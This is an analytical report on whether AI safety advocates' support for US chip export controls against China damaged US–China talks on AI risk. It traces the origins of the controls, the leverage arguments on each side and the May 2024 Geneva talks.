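# Did the security framing of AI safety damage US–China talks on AI risk?

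## The charge, the reply and the talks in question

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them to China. Some AI safety advocates (people and organisations whose main stated concern is severe harm from advanced AI) have supported these restrictions and described China's progress in AI as a threat. Critics say this undercut talks between the two countries on AI risks. Defenders answer that the restrictions give Washington bargaining power, or the lead it needs to get Beijing to negotiate.

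The advocates include some AI developers, above all Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The critics object to a security framing, in which AI safety is presented as a matter of national security and the danger includes China having advanced AI. A legislator worried only about losing a commercial edge, for example, could support the restrictions without that framing.

### What the chip controls restrict

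Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. During training, the chips process vast amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers. Inference means running the finished model, such as to answer a question. A developer with too little compute trains smaller models or trains them more slowly, and can serve fewer users.

Governments can also ration compute more easily than algorithms and data, which travel over the internet, because the best chips are physical goods from a handful of companies. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Chris McGuire put China's own output of AI computing power that year at about 2 percent of US firms' output.

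The chip controls are the US export rules that exploit this. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group and a prominent critic of the controls, went through the successive rules in a 2025 Cairo Review essay, *A Costly Illusion of Control*. The October 2022 rule already reached beyond American companies and drew in Japan and the Netherlands. A later rule changed the performance thresholds above which the controls apply. Another added many Chinese companies to the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had designed the H20 chip for China to stay within the earlier limits, but in April 2025 Washington banned exports of that too.

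Washington has since both tightened and loosened its limits on chip exports. In January 2026, it approved limited exports of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, the news site Domino Theory reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese orders had been few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

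Renting remained a gap. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could pay to use one in a data centre in Malaysia, say. Didi Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, described the rule that Washington issued against this in November 2026, under which data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must identify their users. The operators also need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The stated aim, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop anyone from using remote access to get round the limits on shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's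 name for AI in general.)

### The talks and the risks they concern

Official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, are meetings between government delegations. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together scholars, scientists and former officials who do not speak for their governments. The best-known unofficial series on this subject is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), in which Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023. Scientists at such a meeting can agree on what counts as a dangerous capability or how to test for one, but only governments can commit their countries to anything. Some meetings are hard to classify as official or unofficial. Triolo describes one in Singapore in 2025, where Chinese academics and safety researchers met with American AI companies and staff from several governments' AI safety institutes.

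The chip controls could harm official and unofficial talks in different ways. A government delegation can spend an AI meeting protesting against the controls, which is what McGuire says the Chinese side did in Geneva in 2024. (McGuire led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, so he is an interested party.) Unofficial talks can suffer when scientists lose access to meetings. Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review that US blacklists were already complicating some Chinese organisations' attendance at international AI conferences.

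Two of the dangers that come up most often in the official talks are misuse by non-state actors and loss of control. An example of misuse is a terrorist group using an AI model to develop a biological weapon. When Bessent announced the talks in May 2026, he said their purpose was to address this danger. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Xi Jinping asked in November for the two countries to ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

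The remaining danger is accidental escalation, in which one government mistakes an AI failure or an automated weapon's action for a deliberate attack. Bessent has said that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), and the two governments have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Ben Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. Bessent also reported an agreement that humans must take part in any military decision involving AI, but Xinhua's account of the same meeting includes only the general phrase about human control.

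The chip controls affect talks on some of these dangers more than others. Both governments can keep a model away from terrorists without giving up any capability of their own. But a limit on how far or how fast anyone develops AI takes away the trailing country's chance of catching up. If the country proposing the limit is also withholding chips, the other can easily see the proposal as one more restriction.

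### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

- October 2022: Washington issues the first chip controls.
- 2023: Chinese and Western scientists begin the IDAIS meetings.
- May 2024: US and Chinese delegations meet in Geneva, in the only official AI talks of the Biden presidency.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- April 2025: Washington bans exports of the H20 to China.
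- May 2025: The Trump administration withdraws the AI Diffusion Framework, a Biden-era rule meant to stop Chinese firms from reaching restricted chips through other countries.
- January 2026: Washington approves limited exports of the H200.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos, a model that had found unknown flaws in software, and withholds it from the public.
- May 2026: Anthropic publishes a policy paper in favour of tighter chip controls.
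- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, and China confirms on 19 May that the two governments will hold a dialogue on AI.
- September 2026: The two sides hold their first AI dialogue inside their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).
- September 2026: After a summit in Washington, both governments announce a continuing AI dialogue and the incident channel.
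- 19 November 2026: The rule on remote access to chips takes effect.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and discuss AI again.
- Mid-December 2026: A fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year is due at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Four links in the charge

In a May 2026 response to Anthropic's paper, quoted by Domino Theory, Triolo argued that publicly tying China's AI progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". For the charge to hold as an account of what has already happened, four claims must all be true.

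1. *AI safety advocates shaped the chip controls or the rhetoric around them.* Triolo traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of steering AI development by restricting hardware, which he says first became popular among AI safety researchers. Memos or officials' testimony that tie particular provisions to the advocates' work would confirm the link. Proof that officials had already settled on the same provisions for military or industrial reasons would refute it as far as the controls go. Funding and career ties are weaker evidence than they look, since a person who moves from a research centre into government may have held the same views anyway. The rhetoric is much easier to check, because the advocates published it.

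2. *Beijing came to see safety proposals as part of containment,* meaning an American effort to hold back China's development. Here the evidence has to come from Chinese officials and scholars, ideally from texts that they wrote for Chinese readers. Complaints about the chip controls will not do by themselves, since a government can resent an embargo and still take a warning about engineered viruses at face value. Suspicion that predates October 2022 would count against the link. McGuire offers an example of an older source of distrust: Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages.

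3. *That view changed China's conduct in talks.* A cancelled meeting or a refused agenda item would support this, if Chinese participants gave the controls as their reason or if the refusal closely followed a new rule. It would count against the link if Beijing kept meeting and kept agreeing to things while the controls tightened. The difficulty is that a protest at the table fits two explanations. The delegation may have lost trust in the other side's motives, or it may simply want the chips and see a chance to ask for them.

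4. *The talks would otherwise have achieved more.* No document can settle a claim about what did not happen. The best support would be a concrete proposal that both sides were close to accepting until a new control intervened. Obstacles that have nothing to do with chips weigh the other way, and there are some on both sides. McGuire thinks that nobody could verify a Chinese commitment to limit AI development. Trump, for his part, said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A president who wants few commitments would probably not have signed many more in a world without chip controls.

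The charge could still be partly true if one of its claims is false. If only the first claim is false, the controls hurt the talks, but other people are to blame. If only the last is false, China became less trusting and changed its behaviour, but this did little harm to the talks.

### The counterclaim

Defenders of the controls say the restrictions help the talks by creating two kinds of leverage. Exchange leverage comes from being able to lift a restriction in return for something. Lead leverage comes from being so far ahead that the other side prefers mutual limits to continued competition. McGuire relies on lead leverage, and wants talks confined to safety while Washington tightens the controls. Anthropic's paper, as Domino Theory summarises it, adds that near-parity would push companies in both countries to release models with less testing and make both governments reluctant to regulate.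 Bessent made the case most simply, telling CNBC he doubted the same discussions would be happening if China were as far ahead as America is. If exchange leverage is real, Beijing should at some point offer safety commitments in return for chips. Lead leverage, if it exists, should make Beijing more willing to accept limits as the gap widens. Washington cannot fully use both, though, because selling the chips to win a concession gives away part of the lead.

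### Who holds which position

Triolo makes the broadest form of the charge, writing in 2025 that US policy on AI and China had blocked progress towards an international safety regime and would continue to do so. The official talks of 2026 are some evidence against this forecast, since they began while the main controls were still in place, but an exchange of views and an unfinished incident channel fall far short of a regime. Triolo wants a standing US–China forum on advanced AI and suggests easing the controls on inference chips to build confidence.

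Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the controls "an act of aggression". He thinks Washington should consider trading chips for safety, which means loosening the controls in return for a pact in which China accepts AI safety commitments. Although he criticizes the controls, his proposal depends on exchange leverage, since the offer is valuable to Beijing only because the restrictions hurt China.

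McGuire and Anthropic take the other side. Bessent is close to them on the value of a lead, though in May he did not say how much of that lead he credited to the controls. McGuire does not oppose talks, but he expects little from them while China believes it can catch up. He thinks China does believe this, and he estimates that it is eight months behind.

Some people between the two camps want the talks but would keep chips out of them. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Mark MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) reject any deal in which China gets more powerful chips for restraining its own models. They also reject using safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, which they say is the job of export controls. Their agenda draws on a proposal by the AI researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer that the two governments work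 towards a shared understanding of the risks and compare ways of reducing them. Their precedent is the 2024 nuclear statement. In their reading, neither government gave anything up for it, because each already thought it wise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and the diplomats only had to negotiate when and where to say so.

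## How much AI safety advocates shaped the chip controls

AI safety advocates probably did not cause the October 2022 chip controls, although they supplied some of the ideas and a few of the people involved. They may have had more influence on the October 2023 update, which more openly targeted the training of advanced AI models. In both years, the officials responsible defended the rules as a way to limit China's military power and keep its technology behind. Very little public evidence links a particular provision to an advocate's proposal.

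### What the two rules did

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first set of chip controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips or parts for a supercomputer. They also needed one to equip Chinese factories that made chips above a certain level of sophistication, and the bureau would normally refuse if a Chinese company owned the factory. The thresholds for factories covered processors and two kinds of memory, including the flash memory that stores files in phones and laptops.

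The bureau said it imposed the controls because China used these goods to build advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make faster and more accurate military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. One official, Thea Rozman Kendler, mentioned China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but she tied it to surveillance and military modernisation.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security set out to "close loopholes" in the rule, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The 2022 rule had covered only chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so a designer could escape it by slowing the connection. The bureau dropped the connection-speed test. The new rule covered any data-centre chip with a total performance score of 4,800 or more. It also covered chips scoring as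 little as 1,600 if their performance was high enough relative to their area. Otherwise a buyer could have combined three 1,600-point chips to match one that scored 4,800.

The update also required a licence for restricted chips delivered to a company headquartered in China, wherever in the world it took delivery, because some Chinese firms had reportedly been buying through foreign subsidiaries. Shipments to many other countries needed licences too, though the bureau expected to approve most of them unless the country was under a US arms embargo. The bureau also asked for public comments on possible rules for cloud providers, because Chinese companies were reportedly using restricted chips in foreign data centres.

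The official explanation for the controls had also changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), referred to "frontier" AI and to large foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The bureau had learned that some chips below the old limits could train such models almost as well as the restricted chips. Safety researchers and AI companies used the same terms in 2023, but that is weak evidence that the bureau shared their motives. Its stated fear was that these models would help China design weapons and fight wars.

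### Triolo's account

Triolo's essay in The Cairo Review traces the controls back to the safety community in several steps. It starts with the idea of compute as a choke point. Triolo thinks the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom "indirectly seeded" this in early papers on openness in AI development. A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others, then identified compute as a key factor. (Clark went on to co-found Anthropic.)

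According to Triolo, in 2021 and 2022 people who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI began to worry about China in particular. They feared that an authoritarian state would misuse the technology, or would be first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and gain a strategic advantage from it.

The idea then reached the government, largely through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Triolo writes that several former CSET staff in the White House and the Commerce Department drove the Biden administration's export control policy and heavily influenced Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser.

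Triolo offers less evidence for the parts of his account closer to the White House. The 2018 report is documented. The link to Bostrom is weaker, because in the passage Triolo quotes in a footnote, Bostrom thought a small group was more likely to gain a large advantage from an algorithmic breakthrough than from controlling most of the world's computing power, which gives little support for rationing chips. Triolo cites no texts from 2021 or 2022 to show that the concern narrowed to China, and he gives no names or documents for his claim about former CSET staff.

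His evidence about Anthropic is firmer but comes too late to explain either rule. He cites a late 2024 essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a March 2025 submission in which Anthropic asked the White House to keep strict controls on chips for China.

Triolo blames the controls partly on the safety community and partly on Washington's enthusiasm for "choke point technologies", which are goods that a rival needs and only a few suppliers can make. He attributes this enthusiasm to Sullivan, critics of China in Congress and think tanks. An official could share this enthusiasm without having thought about AI safety.

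### The people who moved into government

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. He brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help write AI policy, according to records described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Saif Khan, another CSET researcher, joined the National Security Council in 2021. One of CSET's major donors is Open Philanthropy, a foundation co-founded by Dustin Moskovitz, an early backer of Anthropic.

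These ties make influence plausible, but they do not show what anyone proposed. Matheny left the White House about four months before the first rule came out. Khan's earlier work at CSET was on China's imports of chip-making machines and on strategic competition, subjects that concern trade and defence specialists as much as safety advocates.

CSET's own advice in 2022 also did not directly recommend the October rule. According to its review of that year, CSET proposed a new export control system in May, to be shared with allies. In July it presented lessons from the satellite industry, where Washington's earlier attempts to cut ties on its own had hurt American companies. The administration then acted alone in October. Former CSET staff inside the government may have disagreed with their old colleagues.

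Many people in the wider safety community seem to have learned of the controls when everyone else did. A week after the announcement, poppinfresh (2022), in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, summarised the rules for a forum of effective altruists, a movement that has produced many AI safety advocates, and asked what they would mean for the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. This doesn't look like a movement celebrating a successful campaign, though it doesn't rule out quiet work by a few insiders.

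The most direct claim of influence concerns the 2023 update. By then Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute. He told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He was in a position to know, but he was also telling his own staff that their work mattered, and the quoted remark does not identify any provision of the controls.

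### Rivalry with China as the main cause

Sullivan explained the reasoning for the controls three weeks before the first rule, in a speech published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies, but he said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced processors and memory chips. He said the restrictions on Russia earlier that year had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. This had persuaded him that export controls could weaken an adversary over time as well as prevent it from acquiring a technology. He spoke of AI as a source of scientific, economic and military strength, and did not mention AI systems causing accidents or escaping human control.

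The rule's link to this speech is better documented than any link to the safety community. At a public briefing on 13 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the controls reflected Sullivan's new approach and repeated his phrase about the lead, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted.

Tarun Chhabra ran technology policy on Sullivan's staff and later joined Anthropic. In Brookings' *Global China* (2022), a public conversation a week before the rule, he explained how the administration chose its targets. He said there was no point in restricting something that China could copy overnight or buy from another country. Chip-making machines were a good target because they are extremely hard to reproduce. This reasoning about choke points would apply just as well to jet engines.

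The first Trump administration had already used the same approach when it worked to keep China from buying the most advanced chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Sullivan credited his predecessors with pioneering this kind of restriction and said his team had taken it forward.

They had also moved against the Chinese telecoms equipment makers ZTE and Huawei. In a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra dates China's drive for self-reliance to those actions. He said that after that, relying on American technology was a bad bet for Beijing. If he is right, some of China's distrust predates the chip controls by several years.

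Chhabra also linked Sullivan's doctrine to Cold War policy. He said the West had then sought more than a two-generation lead over the Soviet Union. The more relaxed two-generation standard came in after the Soviet collapse, when Washington had no great rival, and he thought rivalry with China was reason enough to drop it.

The evidence of pressure from Congress is weaker. Commerce told Congress in July 2022 that it was reviewing its controls on China, and the administration worked with legislators to stop companies that took federal chip subsidies from expanding advanced production in China. This suggests that Congress broadly agreed with the administration, but it doesn't show that legislators demanded the October rule. At least one member of Congress pushed against the rule, passing on a constituent's complaint that it was too broad and would hurt American industry.

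### What officials believed about AI in 2022

The military explanation was incomplete. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that the development of language models had been "a big focus" when the controls took effect, but that people at the time could more easily understand that the chips went into computers that model nuclear explosions or help design weapons. This was true, he said, but not on a scale that export controls would much affect. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, guessed that such work used at most 2 percent of the chips.

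Triolo similarly argues that Washington justified the chip controls by pointing to supercomputers that model weapons, although the most advanced AI work in China is civilian. So a critic and one of the architects of the controls agree that the most familiar argument for them poorly described what they would mainly affect.

Sullivan's accounts differ slightly. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described the "original impetus" as refusing to give a serious competitor something it could use for its national security, and said that language models later changed his team's view of which products to restrict. In 2026 he told The Wire China that even before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, his team was convinced that AI would transform almost everything and that compute was central to it. Chhabra's recollection is closer to the 2026 account. But both men were speaking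 years after language models had become famous, when having foreseen their importance would reflect well on them.

If they are right, officials in 2022 already believed that more compute would keep producing much more capable models, a view that was much more common in AI companies and among safety researchers than in Washington. Some officials may well have got it from those companies or researchers. Sullivan recalled that demonstrations of AI systems early in his time in office had made an impression on him, although he did not say who gave them.

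Someone can accept that belief and draw a conclusion that has little to do with safety. Sullivan wanted the lead in compute so that the United States would have the strongest AI, above all for national security. On the podcast he called questions about AI as a threat to human survival "too imponderable at the moment", but added that he took them seriously and felt better equipped to deal with nearer-term problems.

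### The controls without the safety advocates

The restrictions on chip-making machines would almost certainly exist even if nobody had worried about AI safety. The Trump administration had begun them, and Chhabra's reasons for them in 2022 did not depend on views about AI. The threshold on flash memory would almost certainly exist too, since someone who wanted only to slow the training of dangerous models would have little reason to include it. Concern about weapons modelling was probably enough to produce the restrictions on supercomputers.

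Safety advocates' influence on the AI chip limits is harder to judge. The Biden administration would probably have restricted some AI chips without them, given Sullivan's doctrine and the Pentagon's interest in AI. But the case for restricting a chip because it can train large models is much stronger if training compute largely determines what a model can do. Safety researchers had been developing that argument since at least 2018, and without their work officials might have set the threshold higher or imposed the limits later.

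Any agency that restricts a product will try to stop people from evading the restriction, so closing loopholes needs no special explanation. The bureau credited its 2023 changes to the intelligence community, comments on the first rule, and press and other public reports. Outside researchers could add technical analysis, such as which unrestricted chips train models nearly as well as restricted ones. If Matheny's claim is accurate, RAND may have contributed this kind of analysis.

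The clearest cases of advocates asking for specific measures come later. In 2025 Chhabra, by then at Anthropic, said the next two steps should be tighter limits on components for chip-making machines and on servicing the machines. Triolo also traces the AI Diffusion Framework, with its rules for third countries, to compute governance. The charge that advocates shaped the controls is therefore stronger for 2025 than for October 2022, by which time Washington had already chosen its course.

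### The safety case for the controls

Some advocates say the controls are a safety measure whatever their origin. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* replies to Zilan Qian, who had argued that Americans damage the cause of AI safety in China by calling the controls "AI safety". The essay argues that the danger of a catastrophe grows as more actors acquire powerful AI, and that the controls reduce the number who can. It draws a comparison with nuclear policy, in which a country can try to stop the spread of weapons and still cooperate on the safety of power stations.

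The essay nonetheless concedes much of Qian's case. It argues that American researchers are wrong to conclude that everyone should support the controls just because few should hold the most powerful AI, since people who agree on that can still disagree about which few. It also admits that the policy's supporters want different things. Some care only about catastrophe, while others see China as an enemy or want to protect American business. The writer falls between these groups and hopes the controls will also hinder surveillance and other abuses by authoritarian governments.

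The writer also sees no clear safety reason to hold back China's frontier models at present, because today's models seem well short of dangerous, and suggests letting Chinese companies rent compute under supervision. This concession weakens the argument, because the 2023 update was designed to make training such models harder. On this view, the current controls are mainly a precaution against later systems, although they already put China at a disadvantage.

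Amodei's 2024 essay, which The Cairo Review quotes at length, relies more on the leverage that a lead in AI would give. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage, partly by denying chips to its adversaries, and then offer to share the benefits with countries that stopped competing with it. In 2017 he had warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The two positions are compatible if a big enough lead ends the race, but Triolo thinks that trying to build such a lead speeds up the race.

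The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, told Sullivan that Amodei's proposal, the best-known safety argument for the controls, sounded like regime change. Sullivan, the official most closely associated with the controls, said he did not want regime change in China to be a goal of American policy.

This makes the safety motive hard for a Chinese researcher to believe. Qian describes Americans who told Chinese colleagues about their work on export controls and assumed those colleagues would approve, or even help. But anyone who looked up Washington's reasons in October 2022 would have read about weapons, surveillance and Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead. A researcher in Beijing could conclude from those statements that the aim was to hold China back, without reading anything by AI safety advocates.

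## The Geneva talks of May 2024

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the two governments' first talks devoted to AI. The Chinese delegation used part of the day to protest against American restrictions, and several Americans have since blamed this for how little the talks achieved. The chip controls hindered the talks, though probably less than the American accounts suggest. Washington had planned only an exchange of views, the two sides disagreed about which risks were real, and no published account describes an agreement that the dispute over chips prevented. The participants who have spoken about the meeting do not blame AI safety advocates either.

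### The agreement at Woodside

The talks came out of a summit between Biden and Xi in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The two governments described the agreement differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through government talks. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) also recorded an agreement to hold government talks on AI, but did not mention risk or safety. The ministry listed the talks as one of several areas for dialogue and cooperation, along with a working group on illegal drugs.

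So six months before the Geneva talks, Washington expected to talk about dangers and Beijing about cooperation, at least on paper. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote the next day that the Chinese wording was vaguer and advised Washington to set modest goals (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023, *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*). He thought each country's own regulations would do more for safety than any treaty, so the two governments should start by learning about each other's rules and comparing what worked.

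Xi and Biden had already disagreed over chips at Woodside. Xi told Biden that export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests, and that stifling Chinese technology was a way to contain China. Biden said he would keep preventing others from using advanced American technology to undermine US security.

The Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls only a month before the summit, yet Xi still agreed to AI talks. This counts against any simple claim that the controls made Beijing unwilling to discuss AI. But Xi had also complained about the controls himself, so any Chinese delegation that followed up on the summit had good reason to repeat the complaint.

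Sullivan thought the Chinese leaders meant what they agreed to. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, believed "at a conceptual level" that AI called for some form of cooperation. He also thought they felt far less urgency than the Americans and expected the process to take a long time.

### What Washington ruled out beforehand

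The two governments discussed the agenda several times, according to Han in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, a South China Morning Post report from the day of the meeting. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang agreed in April to hold the first formal session, Reuters reported in an article carried by TechCentral.

Han also quoted the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, which thought the Americans were mainly interested in managing the most advanced models, while Beijing would have preferred to talk about developing AI together. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Han that even if Washington refused to do that, China could gain insight and influence by attending, and show itself to be a responsible power.

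Senior US officials briefed reporters on the Friday before the talks, on condition of anonymity. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) quoted one as saying that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", which include the chip controls. The official also ruled out technical collaboration and joint work on frontier research. Washington had therefore publicly refused both relief from the controls, which Xi had asked for at Woodside, and joint development, which the Institute for China-America Studies thought Beijing wanted. That left the two sides to discuss risk, which mattered more to the Americans.

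Even on risk, the officials expected no joint statement and no particular results. They described the meeting as an exchange of views on technical risks and a chance for each side to communicate its "respective areas of concern". One official gave another reason for meeting, which was that Washington would have more credibility with other countries on AI safety if they saw it engaging seriously with Beijing.

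One of the American concerns was China's use of AI. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* quoted an official who said that China was rapidly deploying AI in its military and security sectors, often in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies. The official added that Washington had "taken targeted actions to address those risks". The official did not list the actions, but the chip controls fit the description, since the Commerce Department had justified them by China's military use of AI. If Chinese military AI was one of the risks for discussion, Chinese diplomats had an obvious reason to bring up the controls, which made them hard to keep out of the talks.

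Washington was also considering further restrictions that spring. Reuters had reported plans to keep China and Russia from using the proprietary American models that power chatbots. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary published by the Singapore research school RSIS a week after Geneva, noted that such a rule would add to the chip controls and a proposed limit on cloud computing. Its writer, Manoj Harjani, expected export controls to complicate any future talks because the two governments could not fully separate AI from the rest of their relationship.

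### Who sat on each side

Chhabra, from Sullivan's staff, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. According to the White House, the delegation included officials from the White House and the State and Commerce Departments. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, also took part.

Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the other side. His delegation drew on five more bodies:

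- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the state planning agency
- the Cyberspace Administration, which had taken the lead on China's AI regulations
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Office

About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times (2024).

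According to McGuire's later summary, the Americans sent leading technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats. This fits poorly with the list of Chinese ministries, since four of the six bodies deal with technology, industry or regulation at home. Sheehan had also noted that the science ministry led China's delegation to the British AI Safety Summit in 2023. The four bodies' representatives may have been junior or said little, but the Chinese government named only Yang, so it is hard to tell. The three American officials whose names are public all held policy jobs, though McGuire may have had less prominent colleagues in mind. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) contradicts him more directly, describing the Geneva channel as the work of generalist diplomats and security council staff, with technical expertise "sorely lacking".

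Yang's role is better evidence of what Beijing wanted. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles international negotiations on AI governance, but it did not lead the delegation. A Chinese commentator who writes the newsletter Geopolitechs concluded that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with Washington, with AI safety secondary. Choosing a department that deals with the United States every day may also have been an easy compromise, since Sheehan had written after Woodside that China's leaders were sending mixed messages about which agency would represent the country on AI.

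The American choice of delegates could have looked much the same to the Chinese side. Chhabra helped design the chip controls and the Commerce Department administers them, so the delegation was well suited to hear Chinese complaints about the controls. Commerce had another reason to attend, because it housed the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models.

### The two readouts

Each government published a short summary, or readout, the day after the meeting. The White House issued its readout through the National Security Council. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's North America department posted China's on social media, and Geopolitechs translated it.

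| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry, as translated by Geopolitechs |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professionally, and constructively" |
| Subjects | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance and other concerns |
| Principles | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy if all countries are to benefit | AI should be people-centred, beneficial, safe and fair |
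| International rules | Keep building a global consensus | The United Nations should play the leading role |
| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | "Stern stance" on US restrictions and pressure |
| Next steps | Keep lines of communication open while competing | Carry out what the two leaders agreed in San Francisco |

Each complaint takes up one sentence, and neither government mentioned the other's. The Chinese complaint is slightly harsher in the original. The newsletter Geopolitechs translated *daya* as "pressure", but the word is closer to "suppression", which the newsletter used in its own commentary.

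The White House never explained the charge of misuse. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, reported for the Associated Press that the National Security Council spokeswoman did not say what kind of misuse she meant or who else was responsible. Geopolitechs guessed that the charge referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and suspected that the Biden administration was partly addressing American voters in an election year. Officials' remarks before the meeting suggest that military uses were at least as important.

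The last item on the Chinese text's list of subjects refers to the concerns of each side, although Geopolitechs translated it as "other issues of mutual concern". The original wording is very close to the "respective areas of concern" that the American official had promised reporters. Both governments had apparently allowed for grievances. If so, the Chinese delegates were keeping to the agenda when they protested about the chip controls, and so were the Americans when they complained of misuse.

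Both governments called the discussion constructive, but diplomats use that word freely, and "candid" usually means that people disagreed. Still, the Chinese ministry chose to credit the Americans as well as its own side with presenting their views of AI's risks and the measures they were taking. Geopolitechs called the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but described the mood as quite positive and predicted another round, although none followed under Biden.

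### What participants said later

The most critical accounts date from May 2026, when Trump was about to meet Xi in Beijing and people in Washington were arguing about whether to restart the talks. Four people who had been in Geneva told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. They said the Chinese dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The high hopes are a little surprising, because officials had firmly played down the meeting two years earlier. Officials may have hoped for more than they admitted publicly, or participants may have remembered the talks as more disappointing than they seemed at the time.

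The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that the Chinese refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips. This is hard to reconcile with the Chinese readout or with Bloomberg's report from the same month, in which both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. The accounts would fit together better if the Chinese had refused to go into detail, rather than refused to discuss safety at all.

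McGuire draws the most hostile conclusion from the complaints, which he thinks revealed that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology and close the gap with the United States. He does not say whether he attended the talks.

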